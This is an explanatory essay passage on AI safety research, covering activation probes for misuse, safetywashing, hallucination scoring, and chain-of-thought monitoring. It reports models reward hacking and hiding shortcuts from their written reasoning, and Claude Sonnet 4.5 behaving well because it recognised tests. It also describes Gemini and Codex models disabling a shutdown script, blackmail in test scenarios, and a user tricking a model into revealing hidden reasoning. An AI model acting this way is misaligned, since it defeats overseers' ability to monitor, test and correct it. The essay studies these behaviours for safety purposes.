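A cascade reduces this problem. Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the uncertain cases to Flash. The cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although most of these comparisons have wide uncertainty. The team gives two figures for the share of prompts that the most accurate version sent to Flash, 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

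The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, to search for better designs. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at one that also relies on the highest scores instead of an average. This design was about as accurate as the team's own.

Google has since put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that work. They don't report how accurate the probes have been in use.

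### The probe in Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's probe looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reads activations from all the model's layers and follows the answer as the model writes it. When it passes an exchange to the larger classifier, the system combines both scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The researchers kept the probe's score because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to defeat Anthropic's safeguards, the probe and a small classifier together did better than either alone, and better than two classifiers together.

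In December 2025 Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, recording what the system would have done without letting it interfere. Out of every million exchanges, the probe would have sent about 55,000 to the second stage, which would have cleared about 99% of them, and the system would have refused the remaining 500 or so. This refusal rate of 0.05% was far below the 0.38% reported for the first generation, but slightly above the 0.036% for the cascade without a probe. The published results end with this trial, so they don't show whether Anthropic went on to use the system to block requests.

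Anthropic also had testers try to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning a method that produced harmful detail on more than five of the questions. Testers of the cascade without a probe had found five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 1.7 would be expected in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is weak evidence that the new system is safer. The result is consistent with the new system being much cheaper to run and no less secure.

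### Monitoring AI agents for hacking

An AI agent can work for hours on a task that is mostly harmless, so a monitor also has to identify which part is dangerous. In October 2026, Goodfire published a report on training and deploying monitors that detect hacking on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A month later, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) presented a similar monitor for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They write that Goodfire described how to build probes into the software that runs a model but didn't release its version openly. Reflection AI provides instructions for using its version with two common programs, but the paper reports only tests, not use with customers.

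Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a summary of the session that it updates at every token. The summary lets the probe take earlier messages into account when a command is ambiguous. For example, a command to erase a database might be routine maintenance or sabotage. For training, a language model divided more than 52,000 sessions into short passages and labelled them harmful or harmless, leaving unclear ones unlabelled.

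The researchers compared the probe with Kimi K3, which they instructed to judge the same sessions. They set each monitor to flag about 5% of harmless sessions in a separate set of data:

| Result on new data | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages wrongly flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Sessions containing harm caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

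The two monitors were almost equally good at recognising that a session contained something harmful. The probe was mainly better at locating the harmful passage, which matters to a developer that wants to block one step and let the rest continue. Part of this advantage came from flagging more passages overall, harmful or not, but the probe also did better when the researchers compared the monitors at equal rates of false alarms. The researchers also read passages from harmful sessions that the probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless, and many appeared to contain something harmful, so some of the false alarms may have been correct.

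Kimi K3 had some disadvantages in this comparison because it is a general-purpose model and got one attempt at each passage, while the probe was trained on labels that took several rounds of questioning to produce. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models were better than the probe at catching harm while keeping false alarms low. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3, which judged each session as a whole, flagged 0.03%.

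The probe also slowed Beam more than its arithmetic alone would suggest. The researchers ran Beam on four graphics processors for 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of the processors, Beam produced 4.8% less text per second, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the loss of output to 0.6% but required a fifth processor.

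### Why developers chose simple probes

Sparse autoencoders once seemed a promising basis for these monitors. An ordinary probe can use any pattern in the activations that separates its training examples, including a coincidental one. Researchers hoped that a probe limited to a few autoencoder features with recognisable meanings would be less likely to learn coincidences, and so would work better on unfamiliar requests.

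Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They trained both kinds of probe to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tried them on prompts disguised in ways the training data didn't include. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, and the ones built on sparse autoencoders did worse. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of its sparse autoencoder research.

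One likely reason is that an autoencoder loses some information, which may include signs of harmful intent that an ordinary probe can still use. The features also have to match the concept the developer cares about. An autoencoder might have a feature for weapons and one for anger but none for a polite request to help poison someone.

Goodfire has defended sparse autoencoders, arguing that most tests used clean labels and new data similar to the training data, which may hide their advantages. That objection is less convincing against Smith and colleagues, who deliberately tested unfamiliar prompts. Goodfire also cites a counterexample, the Japanese company Rakuten, which uses probes built on sparse autoencoders to find personal information in text. But ordinary probes also cost far less to run than a language model, so low cost alone is not a reason to choose the more complicated probes.

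### Users' misuse and models' own aims

The Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI monitors look for kinds of misuse their developers already know about. Security experts can write requests for help with a cyberattack, along with harmless questions that resemble them, and researchers can use both to train a monitor and count its errors. A monitor trained on cyberattacks may not recognise a request about biological weapons. Alfano and colleagues say that extending their method to such requests would take new data, a clear policy and separate tests.

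None of these tests shows that a probe can detect a model's own hidden aims. Alfano and colleagues treat a model that deliberately tries to avoid its monitor as a separate, unsolved problem. Examples of hidden aims are also much harder to get. Researchers can train a model to deceive people and then label its answers, but a probe that works on that model may fail on one that developed hidden aims by itself.

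Some newer probes do look for misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) deals with reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Using simple, artificial examples of code, the researchers found a direction in the activations that goes with cheating:

$$d = \bar h_{\text{cheating}} - \bar h_{\text{honest}}.$$

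Each $\bar h$ is the average of the activations over one set of examples. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for ordinary web text that activated it strongly. One such passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use, which suggests the direction represents more than faulty code. Probes for this kind of signal caught some cheating that a language model missed when it read the monitored model's written reasoning.

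OpenAI has gone furthest in using probes this way. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of monitoring for its own models, before AI reviewers and human staff.

Cheating usually leaves evidence that people can check, such as an answer copied from a hidden file. A model that planned to behave well until it had more power might leave none, and researchers would then have no way to count how often a probe missed such plans. If they did find a probe they could trust to detect them, a company that already runs one probe on every token could add it at little extra cost.

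## Safety gains that come with more capable models

Probes and monitors take extra work, but if models became safer just by becoming more capable, developers would get safety improvements from research they were already paying for. Hendrycks and Mazeika expected capability to help safety in some ways and hurt it in others, and researchers have since measured some of these effects.

### Comparing safety with capability

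*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured which safety tests mostly follow general capability. The title is their word for presenting a capability gain as a safety advance.

They started with 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that the models' scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Model $i$'s capability score is

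$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij},$$

where $z_{ij}$ is its rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, because models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

The researchers then checked whether each safety test ranked the models in the same order as the capability score. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which, when there are no ties, is

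$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. A value of 1 (or 100%) means the two rankings have the same order, −1 means they have the reverse order, and 0 means no overall tendency either way. On every safety test, a higher score meant a safer model.

Take four invented models, two capability benchmarks and three safety tests:

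| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Fairness | Resistance to flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 40 | 20 | −1.65 | 30 | 60 | 80 |
| Beech | 50 | 40 | −0.45 | 50 | 75 | 60 |
| Cedar | 70 | 30 | 0.07 | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| Elm | 80 | 70 | 2.03 | 70 | 70 | 40 |

When two benchmarks rise together, each gets a weight of about 0.71. Elm's rescaled scores are 1.26 and 1.60, so its capability score is 0.71 × (1.26 + 1.60) = 2.03. Ranking the models by truthfulness gives the same order as ranking them by capability, except that Beech and Cedar swap places. Each is off by one rank, so the rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 2)/60 = 0.8$. For fairness $\rho$ is 0, and for resistance to flattery it is −0.8.

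If Elm's developer advertised its truthfulness score as a safety breakthrough, that would be safetywashing, because the score reflects Elm's position as the most capable of the four models. A new version of Cedar that scored 65 for truthfulness with no change in capability would be differential safety progress.

### Which safety tests follow capability

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested were closely tied to capability. As a yardstick, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

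| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everyday ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives answers people are likely to prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognises hallucinations | HaluEval | 56.7% |
| Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resists human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) | HarmBench | −31.4% |
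| Behaves ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

More capable models were better at recognising wrongdoing but tended to behave worse in the games. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge may mostly measure capability, while tests of behaviour measure something else. They warn against assuming this about a new test without checking.

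How closely a safety score tracks capability can depend as much on the formula as on the subject. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's stated probabilities are, averages the squared gap between each probability and what happened. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, where lower is better, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

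These correlations use only the models' rankings, so they don't show how much safer or more dangerous one model is than another, and scores on the adventure games barely changed between models. They also don't prove that capability caused the difference. Correlations with training compute were similar, which makes scale a plausible cause, but developers of large models may also train them more carefully.

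The jailbreak results suggest that training can change how capability relates to safety. Among base models, which haven't had chat training, capability had a −79.2% correlation with resisting human-written jailbreaks, compared with −31.4% among chat models.

### If capability caused the gain

One objection is that a safety gain is real whatever caused it. If a chatbot recommends the right dose instead of a dangerous one, the patient benefits equally whether the developer improved the model's honesty or just trained a bigger model.

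Ren and colleagues accept that rising capability can improve truthfulness and other safety properties, but they argue that total risk can still go up because a more capable model is also more useful to someone planning an attack. They also argue that safety researchers should work on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow, rather than on problems that are likely to disappear.

The weapons results are weaker evidence for the first answer than they look. WMDP measures hazardous knowledge, so a model with more knowledge of biology will almost inevitably score as less safe. Refusal training and monitoring also affect whether a customer can get that knowledge out of the model. The negative correlation shows that developers have more to guard against, not that more people come to harm.

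The objection seems right about accidents but wrong as a general claim about risk. The argument about priorities holds either way, because developers were going to make their models more capable for commercial reasons. The resulting drop in mistakes therefore gives a funder little evidence of what extra safety research would achieve.

### Newer models

Later studies address parts of the same question with different tests and newer models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They compared the results with scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA.

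R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if recorded agent sessions were unsafe. Models with higher MMLU scores did better overall (a correlation of 0.71), but were hardly better at recognising harmless sessions (0.16). R-Judge's headline score is also seriously flawed, because a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. In published scores for 18 models, the correlation between GPQA and safety on this test is only about 0.12. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models on GPQA, looked the safest. That may be partly because it was bad at the tasks, since AgentHarm's main score doesn't separate refusing from trying and failing.

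Wang and colleagues also put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. More knowledgeable models tended to behave worse; the correlation between knowledge and safe behaviour was −0.44. On ordinary customer-service tasks, the correlation between knowledge and success was 0.60. A company that chose a model for its success on such tasks could therefore end up with one more prone to blackmail, at least in these tests.

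Such results can easily change with the choice of models. Wang and colleagues first found an apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents are inclined to use dangerous capabilities, found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between models' safety and users' ratings of them.

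The answer also depends on what a benchmark's makers mean by safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that capability tests with the same label rank models fairly consistently, while safety tests that share a label such as "refusal", "safety detection" or "bias" often have correlations near or below zero. A concept like bias may have several parts, so low correlations don't make these bad tests, but a model can look safer on one and more dangerous on another. None of these studies supports the idea that greater capability generally makes models safer.

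### Why benchmarks reward guessing

Hallucination is a good test of the idea because customers dislike it and developers want to fix it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why it persists anyway.

Some of a language model's factual errors start in pretraining. A model can learn grammar from patterns in text, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from them. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthdays appear just once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage that.

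A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and zero by admitting it doesn't know. Developers who train and choose models for high scores will therefore favour models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting a penalty to match. If the threshold is $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

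$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

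When OpenAI announced the research, it gave the example of two models' results on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first.

### Hallucination rates in autumn 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scores knowledge and guessing separately. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that when the test came out, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

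The firm has since revised the test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}.$$

In other words, it is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. The lowest rates in the table below come from that page, the highest from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "Effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before answering.

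| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | OpenAI | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | Google | 4% |

General capability doesn't explain these differences. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the firm's overall Intelligence Index but had the highest hallucination rate here, while LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, had a rate of 8%. Google's models don't show steady improvement either. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Carbon was much better than Argon at coding and knowledge work but hallucinated at a higher rate.

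Greater capability does reduce the number of false answers, though, and can remove most of them even if the model is no more likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which is 57% of those it didn't get right and close to the rate for OpenAI's models. A model with the same tendency to guess that answered only 20% of the questions correctly would be wrong about 46% of the time.

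Developers can lower a model's hallucination rate quickly. Google cut it by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Goodfire's training with probes also reduces hallucinations.

Rankings now give developers some reason to reduce hallucination. Accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and declines to answer the rest. If it guessed instead and got a tenth of those guesses right, its accuracy would rise by four percentage points, which would add 0.4 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from zero to 100%, which would subtract five points.

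Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the higher index score of Google's model partly to fewer hallucinations. Matching Argon's 4% hallucination rate would add 2.75 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score, a little over half its gain over its predecessor. That gives OpenAI a real incentive to reduce hallucinations, but it reached second place without matching Argon's rate, so a developer can still compete by improving other abilities first.

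### Reasoning that people can read

Written reasoning is probably the clearest case of an unplanned safety benefit of capabilities research. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) popularised the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They showed models a few problems solved step by step, and the models then wrote out their own steps. This raised the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems from 17.9% to 56.9%. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering.

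Writing out intermediate steps helps a model reason partly because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before it produces the next token. Whatever it writes becomes part of its input, so it can store an intermediate result in the text and continue from there. For instance, a model adding up a long bill can write down each subtotal instead of computing the whole sum at once.

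People can also read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. If a coding agent plans to pass a test by editing the test file, it may write that plan down first, and a person or another AI model can step in. Researchers from several leading AI companies, universities and safety organisations argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that this is a valuable opportunity for safety. They think that on hard enough tasks a model has to put some of its reasoning into text, which makes a complicated harmful plan difficult to hide. On easier tasks a model can leave out its real reasons, so monitoring depends on whether it tends to write them down anyway.

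Korbak and colleagues expect several ordinary developments to put this at risk:

- Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in clear English. With enough training, the text could drift into shorthand that works for the model but means little to people.
- Developers may train the reasoning directly to make it shorter, more polite or more appealing, and the model may then write what scores well instead of what it relies on.
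- Future designs may reason in activations and write little or nothing down.

They ask developers to measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. A developer that made a model cheaper but its reasoning harder to read would then at least have to record the drop in monitorability.

### An accidental penalty at Google

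In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google reported that while penalising a model for taking shortcuts during one training run, it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% before the mistake to 36.4% after it, so a monitor that depended on the model to mention its shortcuts would have missed a larger share of them. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so someone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

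OpenAI researchers had deliberately caused a similar effect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and it learned to cheat without stating its intention. In Google's case, a fault in a routine attempt to make the model more reliable caused the effect, though nobody had chosen to train the reasoning. Google offers the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

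Even before the mistake, when there was no penalty, the model left about a ninth of its shortcuts out of its reasoning, so reasoning that mentioned no shortcuts did not prove that the model had done the task properly.

### What commercial pressure does to readability

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep reasoning readable as long as it helps them build products. Engineers can see where an agent misunderstood a task, and OpenAI has AI reviewers check its models' behaviour. But customers who pay for every token will welcome shorter reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Argon used an average of 62,000 output tokens per task in the Intelligence Index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, 62,000 tokens cost $2.48 and 27,000 cost $1.08.

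Shorter reasoning isn't always harder to monitor. Parekh and Goyal's training, for instance, cut padding, which might even help a human reader. The danger is in cutting the steps that explain what the model is doing, because a customer who sees only a correct answer and a smaller bill won't notice they are missing.

Competition also affects who can read the reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it hid the full text of the reasoning from users. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives "competitive advantage" as one of the reasons, along with user experience and keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complain that the company's AI Studio no longer shows detailed reasoning, and one describes tricking the model into revealing it.

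Hiding a model's reasoning from customers may help keep it an honest account of the model's thinking. If customers saw all of it, a company would be tempted to train away anything rude, alarming or embarrassing, and Korbak and colleagues warn about this kind of training. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2024, when it said that it couldn't train the reasoning to please users if it wanted to learn from what the model wrote. But hiding the reasoning means outsiders have to trust the company to read it, act on what it finds and resist switching to a cheaper design that produces no readable reasoning.

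## Byproduct work compared with research done for safety

Customers who see only a correct answer have little reason to pay for research into what other objectives a model might have. Dedicated safety researchers study this anyway, and two Anthropic projects in 2025 give some idea of their progress.

### Finding a goal that researchers had hidden

Marks and colleagues tested whether people could discover a language model's hidden goal. Some researchers fine-tuned the model to have the goal, and others, who didn't know what it was, tried to identify it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, treats the experiment as a direct test of whether researchers can understand what is happening inside a model. The first group knew the goal and could check the others' answer against it, but nobody can check a guess about the aims of an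 ordinary commercial model this way.

Sparse autoencoders worked less well than hoped as the basis for misuse probes, but the DeepMind team considers them useful for finding a model's hidden goals, because an investigator can look through their features for anything odd.

One weakness of the experiment was that the investigators received a dataset that included the documents used to train the goal into the model. These were a small fraction of the data but obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search by meaning. For example, if the goal were to steer customers towards a certain bank, and 500 of a million documents praised that bank, an investigator could find a feature for praising banks, pull up the documents that activate it, and guess the goal without learning much about how the model pursues it. Developers have their own training data, so even this could help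 them. But if a model picked up a goal through trial and error in reinforcement learning, there might be no document that describes it. The DeepMind team thinks the experiment taught researchers a lot about finding hidden goals, but is unsure whether those solutions would work on a real hidden goal.

### A model that knew it was being tested

The other project was part of Anthropic's checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Writing more realistic tests would have taken a lot of work, because the model could also recognise text written by language models, which ruled out most of the easy ways to write such tests.

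A five-person interpretability team led by Jack Lindsey changed the model's activations instead. The technique, called steering, adds or subtracts a direction that represents a concept:

$$h' = h - \alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $v$ is the direction for "this is a test", and $\alpha$ sets how much of that direction to subtract. In a model with three activations, suppose $v$ is (0, 1, 0), $\alpha$ is 2, and a test prompt produces (2, 3, 1). Steering changes the activations to (2, 1, 1), and the model then behaves as if the prompt looked less like a test. With its awareness of being tested partly removed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

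The 8% could be misleading if the direction also contained something related to bad behaviour, since subtracting it might then cause bad behaviour that would never otherwise occur. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. One way would be to subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether the model misbehaves just as often.

Product demand would probably not have produced this work, since a customer would have been happy with 0% and the steered version was never for sale. The technique is commercially ordinary, however. Goodfire sold something similar in its first product, and simple steering worked at least as well here as sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent far more effort.

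### Low risk because of limited ability

Neither project lets anyone certify that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. It claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour would very probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment. The report also lists ways this could be wrong, including that models may be more aware of testing than Anthropic believes. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

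The evaluation group METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the success of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

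The review was fairly quick and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. Evaluation awareness had already come up in March, when METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, because a model that recognises tests may weaken the assessment.

Limited ability is a poor long-term safeguard, since the same companies are working to remove the limits. A few weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger of AI taking over AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

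These reviews cover one company, so they don't show how well dedicated safety research works in general. But if interpretability could already rule out hidden aims, the reviewers wouldn't have had to rely so heavily on what the models couldn't do. The low-compute probes that companies use against misuse don't rule out hidden aims either.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured its progress by how accurately they reproduced activations using few features. The team later decided this had been a mistake. A perfect copy would have been very useful, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it slightly would make possible. The researchers learned more when they tested autoencoders on specific tasks and compared them with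 simpler tools.

In December 2025 the team set out a different approach, which it calls pragmatic interpretability. A project starts with a "North Star", a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence. The researchers then pick a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should show whether they are getting closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first and turn to complicated ones only if those fail. Researchers following their curiosity can put off choosing a task, but they should stop after a couple of weeks and check whether they have found anything that works.

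Research done for safety would fail its purpose if it used a bad proxy task. Suppose researchers want to catch deceptive models and test their lie detector on models that write "I should lie now" before lying. The detector could get a perfect score by spotting that sentence, yet miss every model that lies without writing it.

One of the team's own investigations did not require studying activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer that would shut down before the model finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Another group, Palisade,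 later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted even with the same clarification, so the explanation holds for the model the team studied but not for every model.

The methods used in this way of working are much like those of product engineering, but the DeepMind team says that Google gives it plenty of autonomy and that it isn't trying to prove its commercial worth. It also distinguishes its approach from applied interpretability, where the goal is a present-day use, such as monitoring for misuse. The team would study such a use to learn about some later danger.

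A company that sells monitors for AI models will find out for itself whether a probe beats a more complicated method, so a safety team adds little by running the same comparison. The team adds more by doing work that no customer has asked for, such as finding out why a model resists being shut down.

Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. A commenter on the post argued that nobody could have predicted what would come of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that judging research by its expected impact steers people away from such discoveries. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which can reduce risk considerably without "solving" alignment. The team accepts that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to keep doing it, but thinks too many interpretability researchers already prefer that kind of work.

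*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different criticism, that methods will survive because they beat simple baselines, not because they help anyone understand a model. This risk seems real, since researchers might have dropped neural networks decades ago if they had judged them only by whether they beat the alternatives in a two-week trial. But the autoencoder work shows the opposite danger, that a team can spend months improving a metric without learning whether the tool is useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Neel Nanda used the Sonnet 4.5 audit to argue for tasks with a clear connection to safety.

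### Potts's answer to the sceptics

In August 2025, Potts defended interpretability against several kinds of sceptic. Some think the best models will always be too complicated for useful explanations. He replied that neural networks should be easier to study than living things because people designed and built them, and that biologists haven't given up. Others regard AI as engineering and think theory is a distraction. Potts compared them to structural engineers who say they don't need a model of wind.

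A third group believes that interpretability doesn't improve models, but Potts listed cases where he thinks it has, starting with a 2013 project in which researchers used an attribution method to find a better image classifier. He included H3 and the study of attention sinks, though the findings explain only part of what the designers achieved in each case. He also argued that scaling up a simple design isn't always enough. Early transformers handled word order in a way that didn't suit very long texts, and researchers who studied what the models had learned came up with schemes that suited them better.

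He largely agreed with the sceptics about safety. He thought interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, and that the gains so far came mostly from testing behaviour, adjusting training and designing software well. His example was GPT-4o's flattery. As far as the public knows, studying activations did not help anyone foresee the problem or fix it.

Potts considered how he would judge a model's risk if his livelihood depended on it. He would rely mainly on large, varied teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when those tests stopped working.

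That day seems to have come quite soon for the tests that Sonnet 4.5 passed. The audit later in 2025 is closer to the success story he was missing, because work on activations changed the result of a real check before release. It was only a partial success, since steering made the behavioural tests informative again but the researchers still needed those tests to count the misconduct.

Potts also advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety" by improving models and studying phenomena that people care about. This might attract good researchers who find the safety case unconvincing. It would also turn more interpretability research into byproduct work, so whether the advice is good for someone worried about AI risk depends on how much safety comes from research with other aims.

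### Will commercial incentives be enough?

The case for relying on commercial incentives is strongest where a fault stops a product from working at all. A developer might build a house-cleaning robot and reward it for removing dust, only for it to throw away dusty jewellery or rip open a sofa to reach the dust inside. Nobody would buy the robot until the developer had found a better way to specify what owners want, which is one of the problems alignment researchers study. A company that supplies AI to hospitals has similar reasons to work on robustness, as well as legal liability to consider. Its software has to notice when a scan shows the wrong body part or is the wrong way up, because a model trained on correct scans may give a confident answer anyway.

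A more limited version of this view concerns only where additional researchers should go. If the world's richest technology companies are already trying hard to make AI do what they want, a newcomer might do more good on problems that no company has to solve alone, such as how different organisations' AI systems will treat each other. This argument assumes only that one more person would make little difference to whether the companies succeed, not that they will succeed.

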